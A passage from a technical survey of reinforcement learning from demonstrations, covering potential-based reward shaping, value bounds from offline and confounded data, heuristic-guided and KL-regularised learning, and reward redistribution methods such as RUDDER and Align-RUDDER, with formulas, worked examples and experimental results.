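Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, take up that problem. From K recorded trajectories, they compute an optimistic and a pessimistic value for every state, and the true value lies between the two with high probability. The gap between them shrinks roughly as

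√(H⁵/(K·d_min)),

where d_min is the smallest probability with which the recorded policy visits any state at its step. In one of their tests, with 10 steps, 20 states per step and 6,000 recorded trajectories, d_min is at most 1/20 and the formula gives at least 18. The values could differ by no more than 10 in the first place, so the formula guarantees nothing at this size, although the method did reduce regret in practice. Bringing the formula down to 1 would take two million trajectories.

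A handful of successful demonstrations is an even worse fit, because they never visit most states and d_min is therefore zero. Reboul and Halconruy point out that data from an expert alone would leave the upper bounds on actions the expert doesn't take near their maximum, so the learner could not rule those actions out. Recordings of random behaviour avoid this problem because they include bad actions and their results. Reboul and Halconruy also tested a simpler use of the data, adding the recorded steps directly to the learner's counts. This did better than their method for the same number of trajectories, but it requires keeping the recordings, which their method avoids to protect privacy.

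### When the demonstrator saw more than the learner

All of these estimates assume that an action would have worked as well for the learner as it did in the recordings. This assumption fails if the demonstrator reacted to something the learner cannot see. Suppose a pilot takes a shortcut only on calm days, which are one day in five, and gets through every time in the recordings. The shortcut's value is only 0.2 for a learner that cannot sense the wind and would crash on the other four days. More recordings of the same pilot would not correct the error.

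*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates this with a walking robot that chooses between small and big steps. The demonstrator can sense which step size will keep the robot stable, but the learner can't. The learner's best achievable value is 5.0 when unstable and 5.5 when stable, so a good potential should favour stability. Standard estimates from a competent demonstrator's data are 10 for both states, so a potential built from them gives the robot no incentive to become stable. Estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's data are −23 when unstable and −42 when stable, and a potential built from these would penalise the robot for regaining its balance.

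Their remedy is to compute an upper bound that allows for the hidden information. Let p be the share of visits to state s on which the demonstrator chose action a. For that share, the recordings show what happened. For the rest, Li and colleagues assume the best outcome possible:

V̄(s) = max over a of { p · [recorded reward + average V̄(s′)] + (1 − p) · [b + highest V̄] },

where b is the largest possible reward for a step and the V̄ terms on the right belong to the next step. With recordings from several demonstrators, they take the lowest bound for each state. In the walking example this gives 9.0 and 9.5, which are far too high as values but differ by the correct 0.5. As a potential, V̄ therefore rewards the robot for becoming stable.

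The speed result requires the potential to lie between the true value and H. The learner starts its estimates at zero, receives the shaping reward and scales its exploration bonuses by the largest potential. Its regret is then at most of the order of

Σ H⁵ log(SAT)/Δ(s, a) over the pairs that the potential helps to rule out, plus Σ H⁶ log(SAT)/Δ(s, a) over all the others,

where T now counts steps and Δ(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the best one in state s. With ten steps per attempt, each pair in the first group contributes a tenth of what it would otherwise. If the potential rules out nothing, the bound is the one for the same algorithm without shaping.

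When demonstrations are few, the formula for V̄ can give almost no information about some states. If the demonstrator never chose some action in a state, p is zero and the formula assigns that action the best possible outcome. The algorithm of Li and colleagues avoids this by skipping untried actions, but the bound it computes can then be too low. For example, if the demonstrator always takes a route worth 0.6 and an untried route is worth 1, the computed bound is 0.6, which is below the true value of 1 and violates the theorem's condition.

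In the windy grid worlds, one demonstrator crossed a lava field by a risky route only when there was no wind. Potentials based on ordinary value estimates drew the learner onto that route and slowed its learning, while those based on the causal bounds led it to the safe route. On an empty grid, where the recordings had little to add, all the shaped learners did about equally well.

### Trusting a lower estimate and looking less far ahead

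Successful demonstrations are better at showing what is achievable than at ruling things out. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use an estimate of this kind. They take a guess h(s) at the value of each state and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and replace the reward and the discount factor with

r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and λγ.

The smaller discount gives later rewards less weight, and the guess stands in for the part left out. Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while with λ = 0 the learner treats each step separately and picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus guessed value. Training starts with a low λ and raises it towards 1.

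Cheng and colleagues prove that the learner's loss in the original task splits into two parts. One comes from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and shrinks faster when the horizon is short. The other is a bias from relying on the guess. If h is within ε of the true values everywhere, apart from a constant offset, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

The table gives the trade-off for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, taking 1/(1 − λγ) as the number of steps the learner effectively looks ahead.

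| λ | Steps ahead | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 (the original task) |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.19 |

With success worth 1, the last row guarantees nothing, even though the guess is off by only a hundredth.

A second result suits demonstrations better because it doesn't require h to be accurate everywhere. It requires that in every state some action satisfies r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s) on average, which ensures that h never exceeds the return the learner can obtain. The bias then depends only on how much h underestimates that return along the best policy's path. In a deterministic task, a designer can meet this condition with one successful demonstration by setting h to the discounted return that followed each recorded state and to zero in every other state. On the lock, a perfect demonstration then gives no bias even at λ = 0, and the task becomes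 ten one-step choices. If the demonstration takes a detour, h is zero in the states on the shorter route, and the learner may stay on the detour until λ has risen.

The condition fails when outcomes are random. If the same actions succeed 35% of the time and the designer keeps only the successful demonstrations, the recorded returns overstate what the learner can expect.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, over 30 runs per task. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, their version converged, while plain soft actor-critic and a version with potential-based shaping did poorly. On four tasks with frequent rewards, they fitted the guess to recordings from policies of mixed quality. Their version usually learned faster on these tasks, though the gain was minor on one and the final result may have been worse on another.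 Adding the same guesses as potentials gave worse results than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the altered scale of the rewards and to the horizon, which potential-based shaping does not shorten.

### Counting demonstrations

How much interaction does each extra demonstration save? *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) answers this for a method that first clones the demonstrator and then penalises the learner for departing from the clone. With N recordings, the cloned policy π_BC gives action a in state s the probability

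(times the expert took a in s + 1)/(visits to s + A).

The learner then maximises its return minus λ times the divergence between its policy π and the clone, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to adding a reward at every step:

−λ log[π(a|s)/π_BC(a|s)].

After ten perfect recordings of the lock, the clone makes the recorded press with probability 11/14 and each of the others with probability 1/14. A learner that always makes the recorded press loses 0.24λ per step, while one that always makes one particular other press loses 2.64λ. The penalty is therefore a resemblance reward, and it is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

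A short argument limits the distortion. Suppose the expert is within ε_E of the best policy and its divergence from the clone is D. Under the penalised objective, the expert scores at least V* − ε_E − λD. A learner within ε_RL of the best penalised score does at least as well, less ε_RL, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. Its loss in the original task is therefore at most

ε_E + ε_RL + λD.

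More recordings make D smaller, so the designer can afford a stronger penalty, and a stronger penalty makes the search shorter. In a task with S states, the number of attempts needed is of the order of

H⁶S³A²/(Nε²),

so ten times as many demonstrations cut the ceiling on further interaction to a tenth.

The absolute numbers are much less useful. The lock has H = 10, A = 4 and S = 11, counting the dead end. For ε = 0.1 and ten demonstrations, the formula gives about 200 billion attempts, but a systematic learner solves the task in 31. Part of the overestimate comes from the bound on D, which is about 23,000 at 95% confidence, while the exact value of D is 10 × log(14/11) = 2.4.

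The assumption of a near-optimal expert also matters. If only the last press is wrong in all ten recordings, a learner that samples from the clone opens the lock about once in 123 attempts. If the first press is wrong instead, the other nine steps of each recording take place in the dead end, so the recordings contain nothing about the later positions. The clone then opens the lock once in 3.7 million attempts, less often than pressing at random would.

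*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with neural networks, penalties of this type can make learning slow, unstable and suboptimal for commonly used kinds of cloned policy. The theorem requires the clone to give every action some minimum probability, which keeps the penalty bounded. The penalty has no such bound when the clone is a narrow bell curve over continuous actions, and making the curve ten times narrower multiplies the penalty for a given deviation by about a hundred. Rudner and colleagues fixed the problem by using a non-parametric clone instead.

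### Information in each step

Arumugam and colleagues call a task *ε-information-sparse* if their measure of how much an action reveals about the return is at most ε for every policy the learner might start with. They write this measure as I(A; Z | S), for action A, return Z and state S. A bonus based on distance to the goal helps because, with it, different actions lead to different returns in almost every state.

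The definition depends on the starting policies, so a demonstration can ease the shortage of information without any added reward. If a learner starts from a policy cloned from ten perfect demonstrations, its first press on the lock carries 0.033 bits about the outcome, about 17,000 times as much as a random learner's, because a correct first press now leads to success 11% of the time. Arumugam and colleagues do not derive a bound on the number of attempts from their measure, and they leave open how an algorithm should use it.

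Other proofs show that a reward at the end of the episode can be enough. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which every step has a reward but the learner sees only the total. Its systematic explorer needs about C·H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the functions it must learn. The *coverability* C is small when a single distribution of states and actions covers fairly well everything that any policy would visit. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that when learning from a fixed set of recordings with good coverage, outcome rewards are no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

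Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the learner knows the dynamics and the reward depends on d unknown parameters. About d²/ε² attempts are enough if the learner sees the reward for each step, but the number grows exponentially in d if it sees only the total. They show that fitting a model of the step rewards first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because a wrong model may keep the learner away from the data that would correct it. Their algorithm instead revises the rewards and the values together.

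### Which assumptions fail in large experiments

Most of these bounds rely on counting visits to individual states. A robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so nearly every count is zero or one and the exploration bonuses never shrink. The number of states can also grow quickly. The original lock gives no feedback until the end, so its state has to include every press so far. That makes 349,525 states before the final press, and a bound that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the number of positions. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* has a version that replaces the states with d numerical features, but the rewards and dynamics must be linear in those features, and the learner must know the features in advance, whereas a neural network has to learn its features while it trains.

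A few successful recordings give poor coverage because they follow a narrow path, which the learner leaves as soon as it explores. Off that path, upper-bound methods cannot use the recordings to rule out bad actions. Lower estimates and cloned policies need less coverage, since covering the states that a good policy visits can be enough. They still depend on the quality of the recordings, because a single early mistake can leave the rest of the task undemonstrated.

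## Simulation experiments with potentials built from demonstrations

A few demonstrations rarely cover as much as the theorems on learning speed require, so only experiments can show whether a potential built from those demonstrations is useful. In a simulation, the researcher knows the task reward exactly and can score the finished policy on that reward alone, excluding any rewards added to guide learning.

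### Similarity to the demonstrator's choices

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential from recorded pairs of state and action. They rescale every state variable to run from 0 to 1 and define

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−‖s − s_d‖²/2σ),

where the maximum runs over the recorded states s_d in which the demonstrator took action a. With σ = 0.2, a state at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest such recording has a potential of 0.98 for that action, and one at a distance of 0.5 has 0.54. An action the demonstrator never took has a potential of 0 everywhere.

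Since similarity falls with distance, the action with the highest potential in any state is the one the demonstrator took in the nearest recorded state. A learner that always picked this action would simply imitate the demonstrator. Brys and colleagues instead use the potential to guide a learner that also receives the task reward. They can give it the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), set its initial Q-values to Φ(s, a), or do both.

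They compared this learner with an unaided one and with two methods based on a decision tree, a classifier that predicts the demonstrator's action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. The first method used the tree directly as a policy. The second, called HAT, set the initial Q-value of the tree's predicted action to 1 and those of all other actions to 0, then learned from the task reward. They recorded ten demonstrations of each type and ran ten trials with each demonstration, for a total of 100 trials per type.

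The first task was to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The demonstrator was a trained, near-optimal learner that made 5% of its moves at random. With a potential built from 128 recorded steps, a learner improved much faster than one without help. HAT did worse, because 128 steps were too few to build a good tree.

Brys and colleagues then varied the length of the recording from 1 step to 4,096. The potential led to near-optimal policies with recordings orders of magnitude shorter than the tree needed. Two well-chosen steps, one push to the left and one to the right, were enough because they divide the states along a flat boundary, and a linear rule of this kind can balance a pole.

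With the longest recordings, the order reversed, and both the tree alone and HAT beat the potential. Brys and colleagues explain that the tree smooths out the random moves, whereas the potential uses every recorded step individually. The maximum in the formula probably makes this worse, since an extra sample can raise a potential but never lower it. A recording of 4,096 steps contains about 200 random moves, and about half of them go the wrong way. If one of those wrong moves lies at a distance of 0.1 from some state, the wrong action has a potential of 0.98 there, which is close to the highest potential the right action can have.

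The second task was a version of the video game Super Mario Bros, with points for finishing a level, collecting coins and so on. Each demonstration was a single run by one of four demonstrators:

| Demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Poorly trained learner | 962 |
| Hand-coded rule (move right, sometimes jumping or running) | 1,250 |
| Human player | 1,924 |
| Near-optimal trained learner | 2,619 |

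With each of the four demonstrators, the learner using the potential matched or beat the alternatives over 1,000 episodes, in both average score during training and final score. Even a run by the weakest demonstrator made it learn much faster than the unaided learner, while HAT got only a small initial benefit from the same run. The tree on its own copied the hand-coded rule best and the human player worst, because the human's moves were inconsistent.

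### Added reward or starting values

In the Mario experiments, the learner used the potential only to set its initial Q-values, so the results don't show that a shaping reward helps. Brys and colleagues report that initialization alone worked better there than initialization combined with the shaping reward, though they give no figures. In pole balancing, combining the two worked best.

One possible reason is that the learner didn't add the potential back before comparing actions, which is necessary when the potential depends on the action. Brys and colleagues say that this form of shaping preserves the order of policies, but their description of the method doesn't include this step.

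If the learner updates each estimate using the action it actually takes next, the shaping terms cancel in W = Q + Φ, and W follows the ordinary update for the task reward alone. A learner that uses the potential both as its initial Q and in the shaping reward therefore starts with W = 2Φ. If it chooses actions by W, the shaping reward only doubles the initial values from Φ to 2Φ. If it chooses by Q, which is W − Φ, it starts by favouring the demonstrated action but ends up penalising it. The penalty changes its choice wherever the true values of two actions differ by less than their potentials do.

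Initial values alone never create this penalty, which could explain the Mario result. Another possible cause, according to Brys and colleagues, is that their Mario learner saw only part of the game's state and so could behave abnormally.

### A reward inferred from the recordings

Similarity to single recorded steps gives the learner little guidance far from the demonstration. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to summarise the demonstrator's aims instead. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Their version requires no model of the dynamics and produces a weighted sum of features of the state,

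R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s).

Suay and colleagues' static method uses R itself as the potential. Their dynamic method treats R as a bonus and uses dynamic potential-based advice to learn a changing potential from it. They believed that both methods left the best policy unchanged, but Behboudian and colleagues later disproved this for dynamic advice.

They tested both methods in a maze and in Mario, with ten human demonstrations for each. In the maze, the learner lost 1 point for every step and 10 for hitting a wall, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. The Mario learner now received 27 state variables and played randomly generated levels. The table gives averages over 25 trials in the maze and 10 in Mario.

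| Learner | Maze, total over 150 episodes | Maze, final score | Mario, total over 20,000 episodes | Mario, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −152,000 | −223 | 20.1 million | 1,410 |
| Static potential | −94,000 | −166 | 22.3 million | 1,432 |
| Dynamic potential | −114,000 | −268 | 25.7 million | 1,399 |
| Similarity potential (Brys and colleagues) | −160,000 | −186 | 22.3 million | 1,268 |
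| HAT | −150,000 | −222 | 13.3 million | 867 |

In the maze, the static potential cut the total cost by 38%, even though its first episode was the worst of any method. The final scores did not differ significantly. In Mario, the dynamic method passed the demonstrators' average of 1,224 points after about 4,000 episodes, while the unaided learner took 11,000. Shortening each demonstration from 953 steps to 500 or 100 slowed the dynamic method but had no significant effect on its final score.

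The similarity potential produced a good first episode in the maze but the worst total. HAT did much the same at first, starting well and getting worse after about ten episodes. Suay and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for each step. The demonstrated actions start with positive estimates, but every actual return in the maze is negative until the learner is close to the goal, so the learner soon abandons them for untried actions.

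In Mario, the similarity potential gave a higher total score than unaided learning, but its final score was about 10% lower. Suay and colleagues call the difference in final scores significant, but their test gives p = 0.059. They expect the learner to catch up eventually, because the potential should not change the best policy, and they blame the imperfect demonstrations for slowing it down.

### Learned densities and discriminators

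A fixed similarity formula works poorly when the state has many interdependent variables, as with the joints of a robot arm. In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) therefore trained neural networks to learn which state-action pairs resemble the recorded ones.

Their first potential uses a *normalising flow*, a network that turns a simple bell curve into a complicated probability distribution through a series of reversible steps. It learns the density p(s, a) of the recorded pairs, and the potential is

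Φ(s, a) = c log[p(s, a) + ε],

where c sets the scale and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. Leaving ε aside, a pair with a thousandth of another's density has a potential 6.9c lower. The second potential comes from a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces imitations of the recorded pairs and another, the discriminator, learns to score real pairs higher. The discriminator's score, multiplied by c, is the potential.

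Both potentials depend on the action, and Wu and colleagues correct for this with a policy that maximises Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is learned from the shaped reward.

The experiments used a simulated arm that had to insert a peg into a hole or move an object to a target. The learner received −1 per step until it succeeded and 0 afterwards, and each episode lasted 40 steps. With near-optimal demonstrations, the learner reached the goal in all five runs using the flow potential and in four using the discriminator potential. An unaided learner using the same algorithm, TD3, never reached the goal, which is fairly direct evidence that the potentials helped with exploration. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded from only some starting positions.

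Wu and colleagues then tested demonstrations that conflicted with the task. In a two-dimensional version of peg insertion, they supplied demonstrations that lifted the peg too high, along with actions that pushed it off the best route at points the route had to pass through. Both shaped learners still found the best policy. The alternative method, which trained the policy on the task while penalising departures from the demonstrated actions, settled on a worse policy when the task had a weight of 0.0001 and did better when the weight was 0.01. The potential also has settings to choose, and Wu and colleagues warn that if it rises too sharply around the recorded pairs, the learner can get stuck in a local optimum.

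Wu and colleagues also tried the discriminator on a real arm, with a fixed starting position and a partial reward for holding the peg above the hole. The arm learned a good policy in about 200 episodes, while unaided TD3 did not find the hole. Performance later fell for a while, which they attribute to the learner straightening its path to save time and hitting the holder more often. The learner was therefore departing from the demonstration to pursue the task reward, as it should.

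### One demonstration as a series of goals

All of these methods except those of Suay and colleagues need the demonstrator's actions. Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, use a single recording of states. At step t, the learner sees its own state s_t together with the demonstrator's next state, which serves as a temporary goal g_t. The potential is minus the distance to that goal,

Φ(s_t, g_t) = −d(s_t, g_t),

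and the shaping reward is γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t, g_t).

Suppose the demonstrator walks in a straight line across a grid and the learner is level with it, so the learner's goal is one square ahead. With γ = 0.99, a step forward leaves the next goal one square ahead and earns a reward of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Staying put leaves the goal two squares ahead and earns 1 − 1.98 = −0.98, while a step backwards earns 1 − 2.97 = −1.97. The learner therefore gets immediate feedback on whether it is keeping up with the demonstrator.

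D-Shape also relabels the learner's past steps, using states the learner reached as goals. A step that failed to approach the demonstrator's state becomes an example of how to reach some other state. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal with the goals included is also optimal for the original task, whatever sequence of goals it follows. The task reward doesn't depend on the goals, so the best action in a state doesn't either. The proof makes independence assumptions about how the goals change, and the implementation satisfies these assumptions only approximately.

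The experiments used empty grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares. The learner started in one corner and received a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the opposite one. Wang and colleagues used one optimal demonstration and three that ended short of the goal, by 2, 4 or 6 squares on the smaller grids and 4, 8 or 12 on the largest. Over 30 runs, D-Shape reached the best return with each of the four demonstrations. With the optimal one, it also learned faster than plain Q-learning and a version of the method of Brys and colleagues adapted to recordings of states.

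The closest competing method subtracted the distance to the demonstrator's next state from the reward at every step. With a well-tuned weight on this distance, it also reached the best return for every demonstration, but more slowly and less consistently than D-Shape. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight to 25, its return moved away from the best.

When Wang and colleagues removed relabelling from D-Shape, it kept much of its advantage over Q-learning. When they also removed the shaping reward, it did about as well as plain Q-learning, so showing the learner the demonstrator's next state was not enough on its own. They did not test mazes or obstacles, where the distance to the demonstrator can be misleading.

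### Rewards from a model of future states

Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, study a learner that trains entirely on stored trajectories and never acts in the environment. They first train a model of the states that tend to follow a given action in the data, with sooner states counting for more. For a goal g, the reward for taking action a in state s is then, in its exact form,

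r(s, a, g) = −average of ‖s⁺ − g‖²,

where s⁺ is a future state from the model. In practice they use an estimate that is cheaper to compute. The reward is high when the data suggest that the action leads to states near the goal.

They call the squared distance a potential in their proof, but the method is not potential-based shaping, because its reward replaces the sparse reward in the Q-update instead of adding a difference in potentials to it. They therefore need a separate theorem to show that the best policy stays the same. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that states fewer steps from the goal are also closer to it in straight-line distance. It also assumes that if one state is nearer the goal than another, it is still at least as near after both advance one step under the recorded behaviour. A maze breaks the distance assumption, because two points on either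 side of a wall may be close together but hundreds of steps apart.

The method addresses the weak signal from distant rewards. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps from the goal has a value of −99.3, and one step of progress raises it by only 0.0066. An error of one part in 10,000 is enough to hide that difference. Venugopal and colleagues added small random errors to the value estimates along five expert routes through a large maze. At low noise levels, the estimates fell from one step to the next about a tenth as often with their reward as with the sparse reward.

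On 13 simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, with eight runs per task, the new reward raised the same learning algorithm's average success rate from 20.0% to 44.2%. Success rose from 0% to 56% in a giant maze and from 7% to 37% in a task with three cubes, but only from 18% to 19% in one of the puzzles. Another method, which computes rewards from a graph of the stored states, averaged 35.8% across the tasks. A method that sets itself intermediate goals reached 72% in the giant maze, higher than both other methods.

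These results are evidence about credit assignment, not exploration, because the learner collects no data of its own. The datasets are also much larger than a few demonstrations. Venugopal and colleagues expect their reward to help less on tasks such as a long combination lock, where almost every state is far from the goal by their measure.

### The same score as a potential and as a reward

An experiment that isolates the effect of the potential-based form has to give two learners the same information in different forms. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) comes close to this, although its method, VLM-PBRS, learns from preference labels instead of demonstrations. A vision-language model receives a one-sentence description of the goal and two images from the learner's attempts, and picks the image closer to the goal. A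 network then learns a score for each image that fits these preferences.

VLM-PBRS maps the score to a range of 0 to 0.9 and uses it as a potential, which is set to zero at terminal states. A second learner receives this kind of score directly as a reward at every step. Both also receive the task reward, which is 1 for each step the object is in its goal position.

Müller and Kudenko tested both the direct reward and the potential on simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. They did about equally well at opening a window and opening a microwave. At pressing a button, turning a stove knob and flipping a light switch, the direct reward interfered with learning, while the potential worked better than the task reward alone. More accurate labels did not reliably prevent this interference. The labels were 70% correct for the stove knob, where the direct reward interfered, and only 55% correct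 for the window, where it did not.

It's less clear that the direct reward changed the best policy. The experiments' settings keep the score between 0 and 1, so a learner at the goal earns at least 1 per step and one waiting elsewhere earns less than 1. Expert policies reached the goal within 50 steps. Ignoring any reward on the way, going to the goal and staying there earns at least 0.99⁵⁰ × (1 + score at the goal) × 100. If the goal scores 0.5, this is about 91. Waiting earns 100 times the state's score, so it is better only in a state that scores above about 0.91. Labelling errors could produce such a state, but even without one, a learner could settle early on a nearby source of reward and never find the better policy.

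In a further test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave a chosen share of correct labels. Over 20 runs per setting, they found clear gains once at least 60% of the labels were correct. When every label was wrong, the potential pushed the learner away from the goal and slowed it at first, but it still learned the task and finished ahead of the learner without a potential. They suggest that the misleading potential may have made exploration more efficient by accident. The learner without a potential also stored up to a million past steps, while the learners with one stored 200,000.

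This also makes the other experiments harder to interpret. If a learner can do better with a potential that points the wrong way than with none, then an improvement over using no potential is weak evidence that a potential contains useful information about the task. A scrambled potential of the same size would be a better comparison.

### Final performance and the invariance theorem

Wang and colleagues' grid experiments are the cleanest test of the invariance theorem, because the best return is known exactly and three of the four demonstrations lead to the wrong place. D-Shape reached the best return every time. Learners also solved Wu and colleagues' peg task despite misleading actions, and Müller and Kudenko's door task despite entirely wrong labels.

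The main exception is the similarity potential's lower final score in Mario, which doesn't contradict the theorem. The learner may have needed more than 20,000 episodes, or it may have compared actions without adding the potential back. Or the potential may have been non-zero at the end of an episode. Mario episodes can end in death, and a learner that died in a state resembling the demonstration would then keep some of the shaping reward for getting there.

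Learning curves from agents trained from scratch cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would start with the best policy found without shaping and continue training it under the shaped reward. If performance on the task reward fell steadily, the shaped reward or the rule for choosing actions would be favouring a different policy. If performance did not fall, slow learning would be the more likely cause of the earlier shortfall.

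## Simulation experiments that redistribute the final reward along aligned demonstrations

Reward redistribution moves as much of the task reward as possible from the end of the episode to earlier steps, whereas potential-based shaping leaves it at the end.

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, relies on progress coming in jumps, as it does on many tasks. Suppose a learner needs a key to open a door with a treasure behind it, and currently succeeds in 10% of its episodes. It succeeds half the time once it has the key, and always once the door is open. The expected return therefore starts at 0.1, jumps to 0.5 at the key and to 1 at the door, and stays flat during the idle steps in between.

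After every step, RUDDER predicts the final return and gives the learner the change in that prediction as a reward. The first step earns the initial prediction of 0.1, picking up the key earns 0.4, opening the door earns 0.5, and idle steps earn nothing. If the learner picks up the key and then wanders until time runs out, the prediction falls to 0 and the learner receives a reward of −0.5.

With exact predictions, no delayed reward is left, because the rewards still to come average zero. After the learner picks up the key, for example, half of its episodes gain another 0.5 and half lose 0.5. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this average is zero at every step when the expected reward equals the change in the Q-function. The learner can then compare actions by averaging the reward that immediately follows each one, without estimating later rewards.

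The predictions come from an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It trains on completed episodes and tends to learn the largest jumps first, because they reduce its error most. A network without memory would have to estimate the return from scratch in every state, and each small error would produce a spurious reward. Consecutive LSTM predictions draw on the same memory, so their errors are similar and largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

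Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on the learner's own episodes. In one grid task, defusing a bomb could earn a large reward at the end of the episode, but each step towards the bomb brought a small penalty and each step away a small reward. RUDDER solved this task faster than Monte Carlo learning, temporal-difference learning and tree search at every delay they tried. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning on 32 and raised the final score on 29, though a split of 29 to 23 could easily be due to chance. The improvement was clearest on games with long delays, such as Bowling.

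### Return equivalence

Predictions contain errors, so the step rewards rarely add up to the true return. RUDDER adds a final correction equal to the true return minus the rewards the learner has already received, so each trajectory keeps its original total reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two versions of a task *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are *strictly* return-equivalent if every trajectory also has the same expected return in both. The strict form implies the weaker one because a policy's expected return is the sum, over all trajectories, of each trajectory's probability times its expected return. The probabilities depend on the policy and the dynamics, which are the same in both versions, and strict equivalence makes the trajectories' expected returns the same too. Since every policy has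 the same expected return in both versions, a policy that is best in one is also best in the other.

This argument assumes a discount factor of 1. Suppose a learner receives 0.6 at step 20, fails, and loses 0.6 at step 200. Without discounting, these rewards sum to 0. With γ = 0.99, the total is 0.6 × (0.818 − 0.134) = 0.41, so the failed attempt has a positive return. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by including γ in its formula. RUDDER's experiments use γ = 1 and episodes of limited length.

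### Aligning a few successes

Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggested human episodes as training data for the LSTM, but a handful is not enough. If every training episode succeeds, the network can reduce its error to zero by always predicting 1, which would assign the whole reward to the first step. Adding random failures lets the network compare successes with failures, but an LSTM trained only on excellent and very poor episodes does not generalise well to the intermediate ones that the learner produces during most of training.

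*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) replaced the LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique from biology. Biologists line up the amino acid sequences of the same protein from different species, because the parts that matter tend to be the same in all of them. *Align-RUDDER* lines up successful demonstrations in the same way and treats the events they share as the important ones. An alignment needs only two demonstrations and no failures.

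The experiments first turn each demonstration into a short sequence of events. An event is a type of change between consecutive states, such as gaining a key, and a clustering algorithm finds these types by grouping similar changes. The alignment software was written for proteins, so each event is labeled with the letter of an amino acid.

The next step is to score possible matches between events. Aligning an event with another copy of itself scores 1/p, where p is the event's share of all events in the demonstrations, and aligning it with a different event scores a small negative number. Matching an event that makes up 5% of the total therefore scores 20, while matching one that makes up half scores 2. Rare events dominate the alignment because they are unlikely to match by chance.

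A program called ClustalW then aligns the demonstrations, inserting gaps where one of them contains extra events. It compares them in pairs, arranges them in a tree by similarity and merges them in the order set by the tree.

Patil and colleagues use the finished alignment to compute a *position-specific scoring matrix*, which has a score for every event at every position. The score is proportional to log(q/p), where q is the event's share at that position and p is its share of all events. For an event that fills a position in every demonstration, the logarithm is 3.0 if the event makes up 5% of all events and 0.7 if it makes up half.

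Finally, the program aligns the learner's episode with this matrix after each step and pays

R = C × (new score − old score),

where C is the demonstrations' average return divided by their average score. As in RUDDER, a correction at the end makes the total equal the true return.

Suppose the demonstrations return 1 and score 20 on average, so C = 0.05. If picking up the key adds 8 points, opening the door 4 and taking the treasure 8, these events earn 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the final correction is 0. A learner that gets through the door and then runs out of time has earned 0.6, so a final correction of −0.6 brings its total to 0. Another learner might climb through a window and take the treasure without using the key or the door. It earns 0.4 for the treasure and 0.6 at the end, so its total is still 1, though it waits longer for most of its reward.

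With γ = 1, these redistributed rewards equal the task reward plus potential-based shaping, if the potential is C times the running score and drops to zero at the end of the episode. Alignment provides a way to build such a potential from very few demonstrations.

### Key events and gridworlds

Patil and colleagues first checked whether alignment finds the important events. In a corridor, the learner had 32 steps to collect a key and open a chest, and received its reward at the end. They counted an important event as detected if its redistributed reward was above the episode's average. After training on 2, 5 or 10 episodes, alignment detected 96% of these events in 1,000 test episodes, compared with 46% for the LSTM. Symmetric random noise would exceed the average about half the time, so the LSTM had apparently learned nothing useful. The measure doesn't count false alarms, where an irrelevant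 step earns an above-average reward.

They then compared complete learners on two gridworlds, one with four rooms and one with eight. The learner started in the first room and had to reach a target in the last in as few steps as possible, with a limit of 200. It received its reward at the end of the episode. Doors connected most of the rooms, but the only way out of the first was a portal with 20 possible entrances. The demonstrations did not cover all of these entrances, so copying alone could not solve the task. The demonstrator followed the best policy but explored at a rate of 20%.

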